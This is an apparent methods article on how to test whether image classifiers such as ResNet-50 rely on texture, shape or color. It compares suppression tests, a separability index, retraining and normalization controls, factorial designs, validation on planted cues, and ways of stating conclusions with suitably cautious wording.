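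The preference for photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence also matters, because such photographs probably contain several strong cues, and a network can lose one and still classify the image correctly. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy per class under texture suppression and 24% under local shape suppression. The 38% loss under texture suppression suggests more use of texture than a 20% loss does, though some of the difference must come from the harder task of telling similar classes apart.

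The order of the two properties did hold in most classes, with the fine shuffle doing more harm than the filter in 88% of them. The classes least affected by shuffling included corn, zebras, spider webs and stone walls, which have patterns that survive being cut up.

The test also gave different results for other kinds of images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets of aerial photographs and found that suppressing texture caused large drops in performance on all of them. This makes sense for classes such as farmland, which have a characteristic surface but no characteristic outline. The result suggests that the test responds to real differences between tasks, but it does not show whether the networks relied on texture or the filter removed most of the visible detail in a picture of a field.

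The results are also hard to reconcile with those from networks trained to use shape. In *The Shape of Events*, a network with a shape bias learned from stylized images did about as well as an ordinary one under both patch shuffle and patch rotation. If shape bias were the same as reliance on global shape, shuffling should have hurt that network more. Kim and colleagues found that training meant to strengthen shape shifted scores on Burgert and colleagues' measure toward texture. They treat this as a fault in the measure, but they expected a shift toward shape because of the training's purpose, not because of an independent measurement of what the networks use.

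### Matching operations by lost separability

Jiang and colleagues try to compare shape and texture suppression at equal levels of damage. They measure damage with their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder the categories become to tell apart after a transformation. The SDI uses simple image measurements instead of the network under test.

They divide each image into 21 overlapping regions: the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths. In each region and color channel, they measure the strength of patterns of different sizes and directions. They reduce these measurements to at most 512 numbers per image and apply linear discriminant analysis, which finds weighted sums that put images of the same category close together and images of different categories far apart. With sixteen categories, there are at most fifteen such sums. They compute the weights from the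 original photographs only and keep them fixed afterward.

Two quantities then describe how well the categories separate. The between-category scatter, S_B, adds up the squared distance from each category's average to the overall average, counted once per image. The within-category scatter, S_W, adds up the squared distance from each image to the average of its own category. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

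J = S_B / S_W

SDI = 1 − J_cond / J_clean

where J_clean is the value for the original photographs and J_cond is the value for the transformed ones.

Suppose we have only one weighted sum. Two cats score 1 and 3, and two dogs score 7 and 9. The averages are 2 for cats, 8 for dogs and 5 overall, so S_B is 4 × 3² = 36, S_W is 4 × 1² = 4 and J_clean is 9. After a blur, the cats score 2 and 4 and the dogs 6 and 8. The category averages are now 2 away from the overall average, so S_B is 4 × 2² = 16, S_W is still 4 and J_cond is 4. The SDI is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. An SDI of zero would mean the categories were as separate as before the blur.

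Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and grid distortion to suppress shape. They applied each operation at many settings and compared retained accuracy where the operations' SDI ranges overlapped. At similar SDI, all five CNNs retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion. The researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, but they limit this conclusion to the operations, models, dataset and measurements they used.

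### Why the ranking reversed

Jiang and colleagues both matched the damage and changed the operations, and their results before matching suggest that the change of operations caused most of the reversal. The table gives retained accuracy, in percent, at one representative setting of each operation, without matching.

| Network | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.13 | 72.27 |
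| ConvNeXt | 64.42 | 74.52 |
| EfficientNet | 75.49 | 72.65 |
| InceptionV3 | 66.51 | 70.00 |
| MobileNetV4 | 70.96 | 72.09 |

Four of the five networks already did worse under blur. Matching changed the order only for EfficientNet.

For ResNet-50, replacing the fine shuffle with grid distortion accounts for about three quarters of the total change between Burgert and colleagues' test and this one. Retained accuracy under shape suppression rose from 27.6% to 72.3%, while retained accuracy under texture suppression fell from 79.5% to 64.1%. The two studies may have used different weights, photographs and scoring rules, but their grayscale results for ResNet-50 differ by only 5 points, so these differences in method are unlikely to explain a 45-point rise.

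Grid distortion avoids some side effects of the shuffle, but it may be a weak test of local shape because it usually leaves parts such as eyes and wheels in one piece. Calculating the SDI for patch shuffle and the bilateral filter would help identify the cause of the reversal. If the networks still lost more accuracy under the shuffle when the SDI was equal, the cause would be the choice of operation rather than matching.

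### Does the index measure lost information?

The SDI has a version of the problem it is meant to solve. Its weights come from ordinary photographs, so a transformation can raise the index by making images differ from those photographs, even if the categories remain as easy to separate.

This problem arises when the useful difference between classes moves to another measurement. Suppose cats and dogs differ in the strength of their fine patterns but not their coarse ones. The index then weights only fine patterns. If a distortion stretches the images so that the whole difference moves to the coarse patterns, the SDI rises to nearly 1, although a new classifier could separate the animals as well as before. Some simpler changes do not cause this problem. J stays the same if a transformation moves every image's score by the same amount or halves every distance.

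The fixed red-green swap would be a good check. The SDI measures each color channel separately, so the swap could raise it, and any rise would come from unfamiliarity alone.

Jiang and colleagues also score the index on the same 800 photographs that determine its weights. With 512 measurements per image, the analysis can find combinations that separate these photographs by chance. Even if every measurement were noise, J_clean would be about 1.9. A new set of equally random images would have a J of about 0.02, so the SDI would be 0.99 without any transformation. Real photographs do differ by category, so the effect should be smaller, but part of a high SDI may only mean that a transformation disturbed accidental details. Using half of the photographs to choose the weights and the other half to score the index would avoid this.

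These flaws could favor Jiang and colleagues' conclusion. Grid distortion moves patterns around and changes their size, while blur erases the fine ones. If the index overstates the damage from moving patterns, a blur does more damage than a distortion with the same SDI, so a network would do worse under blur even if it relied on both properties equally. The index could also overstate the damage from blur, which might leave some differences in measurements that the index ignores. Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separability, but if those use the same fixed weights, they have the same problem.

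Refitting the weights on transformed photographs, and again scoring photographs not used for fitting, would give a better estimate of what remains. This applies the remedy of a retraining control to the index.

No direct reply to Jiang and colleagues, from Burgert and colleagues or anyone else, seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### What the three tests support together

Cue-conflict tests show that texture can determine the answer of a ResNet-50 with basic ImageNet training even when shape indicates a different class. The network also does badly when the arrangement of small parts is broken up. These results do not establish whether texture or the arrangement of small parts matters more on ordinary photographs, because neither Burgert and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues retrained networks on transformed images in their main comparisons. Unfamiliarity may therefore account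 for a different share of the drop in performance under each operation.

Part of the disagreement also comes from the two definitions of texture. What Geirhos and colleagues call a bottle texture contains many local shapes, as Burgert and colleagues define them. A network that recognizes objects from parts and patterns a few dozen pixels wide would fit most of the results. It would classify a cue-conflict image with a bottle texture as a bottle. It would still recognize objects after a coarse shuffle, which leaves most parts whole, but not after a fine one. Blur would remove the details of the parts, while grid distortion would only bend the parts.

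Burgert and colleagues' control for the borders gives some support to this account. With squares 112 pixels wide, the basic ResNet-50 lost only 2.9 points more from shuffling than from the borders alone. The difference grew to 26.1 points at 56 pixels and 47.1 points at 28 pixels. Most of the additional loss from shuffling therefore appears with squares 56 pixels wide or less. A 56-pixel square is larger than the weave of a cloth and smaller than most of the objects. However, the unfamiliar mixture of squares could also do more harm as the squares get smaller.

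### An experiment that could decide

To choose between the two suppression results, a tester needs networks whose reliance is already known. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes a suitable way to make them. Each training image has an object and an added texture, which matches the object's class with a probability p set by the experimenter and otherwise comes from another class. With sixteen classes, the texture is useless as a clue when p is 1/16 and perfect when p is 1. After training, the protocol tests each network separately on images with conflicting cues, images with the texture suppressed, and images with the object suppressed.

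A decisive experiment could combine this protocol with retraining:

1. Train one group of networks on images where only the object's shape predicts the label and another where only the texture does. Use the same objects, textures and augmentations for both, so that the groups differ as little as possible in what they have seen.
2. Apply all four operations (patch shuffle, grid distortion, the bilateral filter and Gaussian blur) to ordinary photographs at several strengths. Choose the photographs without regard to any network's confidence.
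3. At each strength, train new networks on the transformed photographs. Pair a shape operation with a texture operation when these new networks lose the same amount of accuracy. This matches the operations by what a network can still learn from the images, without a fixed index.
4. Apply the matched pairs to the test images of the two groups from step 1. The shape group should lose more under the shape operation and the texture group more under the texture operation. Discard any pair that fails this check.
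5. Test the ordinary ResNet-50 with the remaining pairs, before and after re-estimating its normalization statistics.

If the ordinary network loses more under the shape operation in every remaining pair, Burgert and colleagues' reading is the better one. If it loses more under the texture operation in every pair, the result favors Jiang and colleagues. If the order depends on whether the shape operation is patch shuffle or grid distortion, a single ranking of shape and texture would be too coarse, and it would be more useful to ask which sizes of part and pattern the network needs.

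## Reading the controls together and reporting a verdict

Each control rules out only some explanations, so a verdict depends on the combined results. In an invented audit, three flower classifiers each get 90% of a set of color photographs right and 60% of the same photographs in gray. The control transformation adds a random amount to each pixel, the same for all three color values, which makes the brightness noisy but keeps the differences between the values. For each model, the tester chose a noise strength that shifts the normalization statistics about as far as grayscale does.

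| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on color photographs (%) | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| On gray photographs | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| On noisy color photographs (control) | 88 | 65 | 74 |
| On gray, after re-estimating the statistics | 62 | 86 | 73 |
| On gray, new model trained on gray | 75 | 89 | 83 |
| Points recovered by re-estimation | 2 | 26 | 13 |
| Further points recovered by retraining | 13 | 3 | 10 |
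| Points still lost | 15 | 1 | 7 |

Model A probably relies on color. Noise lowers its accuracy by only 2 points, so it does not fail on unfamiliar images in general, and re-estimating its statistics recovers only 2 of the 30 points it lost in gray. Even a new model trained on gray photographs falls 15 points short, so these photographs lack some useful information. Each result alone would be weak evidence, because the noise may be easier to cope with than grayness, re-estimation cannot fix every kind of shift, and the 15 points may reflect evidence that Model A never used. Collateral loss could still explain all three results, because they would be the same if the flowers had lost their outlines against the leaves. Examining the model's errors after rotating the color channels would help test this.

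Model B is probably fragile. Re-estimating its statistics raises its accuracy to 86%, and this gain cannot come from amplifying color differences, because fully gray photographs contain none. The model also does poorly on noisy color photographs, which fits this explanation, although the noise may also have hidden fine texture that the model uses. The 89% accuracy after retraining adds little evidence, since the new model may have learned to use something else in place of color.

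Model C's results don't support a verdict, so both explanations remain open. Its failures can't be divided into 13 points of fragility, 7 of reliance and 10 undecided, because these figures describe which remedy worked, and a photograph that is both colorless and unfamiliar may need two remedies at once.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control does little harm, adaptation fails, much is lost even after retraining (Model A) | Reliance on color | Lost outlines, or a shift peculiar to gray | Rotate the channels and look at the wrong answers |
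| Control does great harm, adaptation works, retraining works (Model B) | Fragility | Whether the model uses color when it is present | Give objects misleading colors, or suppress color together with another property |
| Control does little harm, adaptation works | Fragility to gray in particular | Whether the control was strange enough | Try a second control |
| Control does little harm, adaptation fails, retraining works | The gray images defeat the original model but hold enough evidence for a new one | Reliance on color with a substitute available, or a shift that new statistics cannot fix | Tune scale and shift with labels, then check whether reliance changed |
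| Every result is in between (Model C) | No verdict | How much each cause contributes | Vary the strength, and compare two networks with matched exposure |
| Gray causes almost no drop | The model can manage without color | Redundancy, or gray photographs in the training set | Suppress two properties together |

### When two properties cover for each other

A classifier that identifies lemons by both their yellow color and their pointed ends may still identify them when only one of these features is suppressed, so two separate suppression tests would suggest that it relies on neither.

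*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyzes a related case in a simple linear model. The model adds the strengths of cues that agree with the correct label, subtracts the strengths of those that disagree, and is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the object has a strength of 5 and two misleading cues, such as a border and a tint, have a strength of 3 each. Reversing one misleading cue gives 5 + 3 − 3 = 5, so the answer is still right, but reversing both gives 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, which makes it wrong. A search that reverses one cue at a time and stops when no answer changes would therefore miss both. Alavi reports that this happened with a ResNet-18 trained to tell cats from dogs in images with four planted cues.

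Removing a single property may reduce accuracy only slightly, even when one property dominates. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022) tested a classifier that received separate descriptions of an image's shape, texture and color. On a dataset built to favor shape, the classifier scored 95% with all three, 92% without texture, 89% without color and 86% without shape. The paper accurately calls each drop the property's "non-redundant contribution".

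A factorial design exposes redundancy by testing every combination of two suppressions. Here is an invented result for the lemon classifier, in percent correct.

| | Shape intact | Shape distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 95 | 93 |
| Gray | 92 | 50 |

If the losses simply added up, the doubly altered images would score 95 − 3 − 2 = 90%. The interaction measures the departure from this:

interaction = both intact − only color removed − only shape removed + both removed

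Here it is 95 − 92 − 93 + 50 = −40 points. A strongly negative value suggests that each property can stand in for the other. A positive value can mean that the model needs both, so losing either is almost as bad as losing both. It can also mean that accuracy was already near chance and could not fall much further.

The −40 could still come from fragility, because a gray, distorted lemon is stranger than one that is only gray or only distorted. The tester should therefore apply two control transformations together and adapt the model to the doubly altered images. *HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) uses the same interaction formula to study ship classifiers, and controls for artifacts by replacing part of a ship with the same part of another. Replacing a tanker's hull with another tanker's leaves the same kind of seams as replacing it with a cargo ship's, but does not change the class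 that the hull indicates. A tester could apply this control to color by repainting a lemon with the colors of another lemon and, separately, with those of a lime. If the artifacts are equally harmful in both, the difference between the two drops reflects color.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed properties in pairs, using ImageNet-pretrained networks fine-tuned on several photograph collections. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained and very low when only color remained. They think this confirms their ranking, but the same data could also be used to calculate interactions between the properties, which would show whether the networks had made up for the loss of texture or color by using the other.

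Even when several features in the images predict the label, a model may learn only one of them. In *What shapes feature representations?*, when two properties each predicted the label perfectly, the networks mainly represented one, favoring color over shape and shape over texture. The other property was sometimes harder to decode than it had been before training. A network trained on yellow, pointed lemons might therefore rely only on color, in which case testing it on grayscale images would be enough to reveal that reliance.

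### Testing the procedure where the answer is known

Before trusting these patterns, a tester can try the procedure on networks whose reliance is known. The synthetic images in *What shapes feature representations?* suit this well. They combine ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors, with 100 images of each combination, so any one property can serve as the label while the other two don't predict it.

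1. Train several networks to name the color, several to name the texture and several to name the shape, all on the same images. Only the labels differ, so every network has the same exposure.
2. Have someone who doesn't know which network is which run the suppression tests and all the controls.
3. Count the correct verdicts. If grayscale hurts a network trained to name shapes, color reliance cannot be the reason, so a verdict of color reliance would be a false alarm.
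4. Add harder cases, such as networks for which color predicts the label only some of the time, or for which color and shape both predict it.

Retraining may mislead even here, because a network trained on gray versions can still tell yellow from dark blue by brightness. It may therefore recover accuracy on a task where only color predicts the label.

Mohammad and Younis tested their own measure in this way. They gave ships hulls that matched a two-way label 90% of the time, although the real evidence was in the superstructure, and trained networks with five methods that discourage reliance on such cues to different degrees. They then counted how often replacing the hull changed a network's answer. Over 45 networks, this rate correlated at −0.94 with accuracy on the images where the hull was misleading. In a separate test, the measure correctly gave a reading near zero for a watermark too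 small for the networks to learn. With planted cues of three strengths in photographs of cars, the readings were 0.82, 0.30 and 0.05. A good validation includes both networks that rely on the cue and networks that don't, because a procedure that always finds reliance would pass a test with only reliant networks.

The planted properties also need to be equally easy to see. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) drew three shapes, three textures and four colored circles on black backgrounds. They made each of the 45 possible pairs of these ten features a class, and divided the classes into nine datasets of five so that each feature appeared once per dataset. After training a ResNet-18 on each dataset, they tested it on all 45 pairs, including pairs whose features came from different classes, and counted how often its predictions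 matched each feature's class. They averaged the results over five runs.

In Wolff and Wolff's experiments, the networks preferred features that covered more pixels. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the ranking, and the networks showed no general preference for color, shape or texture. Preference for a feature fell when its hue varied more, it resembled another feature or it was missing from some images of its class. A procedure that finds color reliance only when the colored area is large may therefore be detecting size.

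They also tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on altered versions of Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images. Its shape bias was 21.4% on the originals and 66.3% after they masked the background, which the texture had covered. Shrinking the masked objects to half size raised it to 87.7%. Since the network itself didn't change, these results show that the score depends heavily on how much of each cue the test images contain. They don't show which version best represents how the network uses ordinary photographs, and a small object on a blank background is unusual too.

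### Watermarks and lightness

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted cues in real photographs, which comes closer to ordinary conditions. They made three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. For each version, they trained CNNs on five random splits of the data with five sets of starting weights. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) in percent, where 50 is equivalent to guessing.

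| Watermarks in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks that had never seen a watermark lost 2.7 points when half of the test images in each class had one. Most of this loss is probably due to fragility, since networks that had seen uninformative watermarks lost only 0.6 points between the same two test sets. The networks for which the watermark predicted "dog" lost 6.0 points when it was absent. Half of their training images had no watermark, so its absence was familiar and the loss must come mostly from reliance on the watermark.

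These figures can be used to check the retraining control. Networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on images without them, so retraining recovers 3.5 of the 6.0 points lost, and the other 2.5 are a lasting loss. A tester who treated recovered accuracy as fragility would misclassify more than half of this drop. Removing the watermark also revealed less of the networks' reliance on it than making it uninformative, which lowered the same networks' accuracy by 13.3 points. Once removed from every image, the watermark could no longer help the networks recognize dogs, but it also could not lead them to mistake cats for dogs.

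A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images, which is more like a typical suppression test. Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles in a set of 30,000 photographs. Networks trained on these images had an AUC of 96.8 on similar images, 87.0 when every image had normal lightness and 64.3 when lightness was unrelated to the class. Networks trained only on normal lightness fell from 89.8 to 87.7 on that last kind of image, so reliance did far more damage than unfamiliarity in this case.

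The study mainly tested attribution maps, and its results are a reason not to use them to confirm a verdict. All five methods marked the watermark as important whether or not it predicted the class. When the watermark was in a fixed place, whether it had predicted the class or been uninformative in training explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance the methods gave it.

Models with planted cues only partly resemble ordinary ones. A watermark is either present or absent and always looks the same, while the yellow of a lemon varies with the light and occurs together with a particular shape and surface. Mohammad and Younis make the same point about their planted hulls, and claim only that their measure ranks known reliance correctly. Clark and colleagues did not control the other information in their photographs and used one type of CNN. Networks trained on a few thousand synthetic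 images may also be more fragile than an ImageNet model, so their rate of false alarms may not apply to it. There is good reason to reject a procedure that fails on these easy cases, but success is weaker evidence that it will work on ordinary photographs.

### How much of a difference is chance

Accuracy on unusual images can vary far more between training runs than accuracy on ordinary ones. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 ten times with each of several methods, most of them meant to reduce texture bias. With ordinary training, the standard deviation across runs was 0.2 points on ImageNet photographs and 3.3 points on edge drawings, where accuracy averaged 22.6%. Two networks could easily differ by five points on such drawings because of their random starting values alone.

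Accuracy also fluctuated from one pass through the training images to the next. The 22.6% comes from choosing the version of each network that did best on ordinary validation photographs. Choosing the version that did best on the edge drawings gives 32.6%. This choice can even reverse the ranking of two methods. pAdaIN beat InfoDrop by 22.3% to 19.0% when versions were chosen on validation photographs, but InfoDrop beat pAdaIN by 31.7% to 29.0% when they were chosen on edge drawings. The tester should therefore fix the selection rule, the transformation strengths and the criterion for recovery, such as regaining two thirds of the drop, before seeing any results on transformed images.

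The number of training runs needed depends on the claim. An audit of one existing classifier can treat its weights as fixed, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of test images. A claim about an architecture or a training recipe needs several independently trained networks, and the confidence interval should come from resampling whole training runs, as Mohammad and Younis did for their correlation.

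A claim about texture in general also needs several datasets or operations. Kalischek and colleagues compared eight methods by their average ranks across datasets. On datasets unlike any method's training images, no method differed significantly from ordinary training. They rightly warn that this does not prove the methods equal. One method, which trains on images that mix the shape and texture of different classes, scored 28.9% on cue-conflict images, compared with 22.2% for ordinary training. Given the spread over ten runs, that gap is about 15 standard errors, so it is real on those images. The rank test is for whether the advantage is consistent across datasets, which is harder to establish, and a handful of datasets provides little evidence of that.

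To compare two models, the tester needs a confidence interval on the difference between their accuracy drops. Suppose one model loses 30 points in gray and the other loses 25 on the same 800 photographs. For each photograph, the tester scores each model's loss as 1 if it was right in color and wrong in gray, −1 if it was wrong in color and right in gray, and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the second model's loss from the first's. These differences average 0.05, or 5 points. If their standard deviation is 0.7, the standard error is 0.7/√800, or about 0.025, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 10 points. With 8,000 photographs, it would run from about 3.5 to 6.5 points.

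A narrow interval around a drop in accuracy doesn't show what caused the drop. Burgert and colleagues report their basic ResNet-50's retained accuracy to within 0.7 points under texture suppression and 1.4 points under the fine shuffle, so chance cannot explain the large gap between the two results. But they disagree with Jiang and colleagues about what the operations destroy, and more data of the same kind would not settle that disagreement.

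Per-class results can show that a drop comes from a few classes, but the most extreme classes need checking. Burgert and colleagues list ladles, coffeepots and chains among the ImageNet classes with unusually strong color reliance. Few people would recognize a ladle by its color, so lost outlines or fragility may explain the drop better. ImageNet also has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the standard error is about 7 points when a class's accuracy is near 50%. Among 1,000 classes, some will look extreme by chance. Picking out the unusual classes with half of the photographs and testing them on the other half would show which ones remain unusual.

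### Wording the conclusion

A report needs to state the operation and its settings, every strength tested, what is known and unknown about the model's training exposure, and the result of every control, including any that failed. It should also name the important controls the tester did not run. Readers need the accuracies themselves, the intervals, the number of training runs and the rule for choosing the final weights.

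The verb should match the evidence, so a suppression test alone supports writing that a model "lost accuracy" but not that it "relies on" a feature. The example sentences below, again with invented figures, go from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

1. After a suppression test alone: "Converting the test photographs to gray with OpenCV's formula lowered this classifier's accuracy from 90% to 60%, for reasons that remain unknown."
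2. After controls on a single model: "This classifier probably relies on color, because gray cost it 30 points, a similarly unfamiliar change that kept the colors cost 2, and re-estimating its statistics recovered only 2, although lost outlines may explain part of the drop."
3. After repeated training, a second operation and a validated procedure: "On these flower species, networks trained with this recipe rely on color: gray cost them 30 points over ten runs (95% interval 27 to 33), the controls left little room for unfamiliarity or lost outlines, their errors followed the false colors when the channels were rotated, and the same procedure gave the right verdict for 19 of 20 networks with known reliance."
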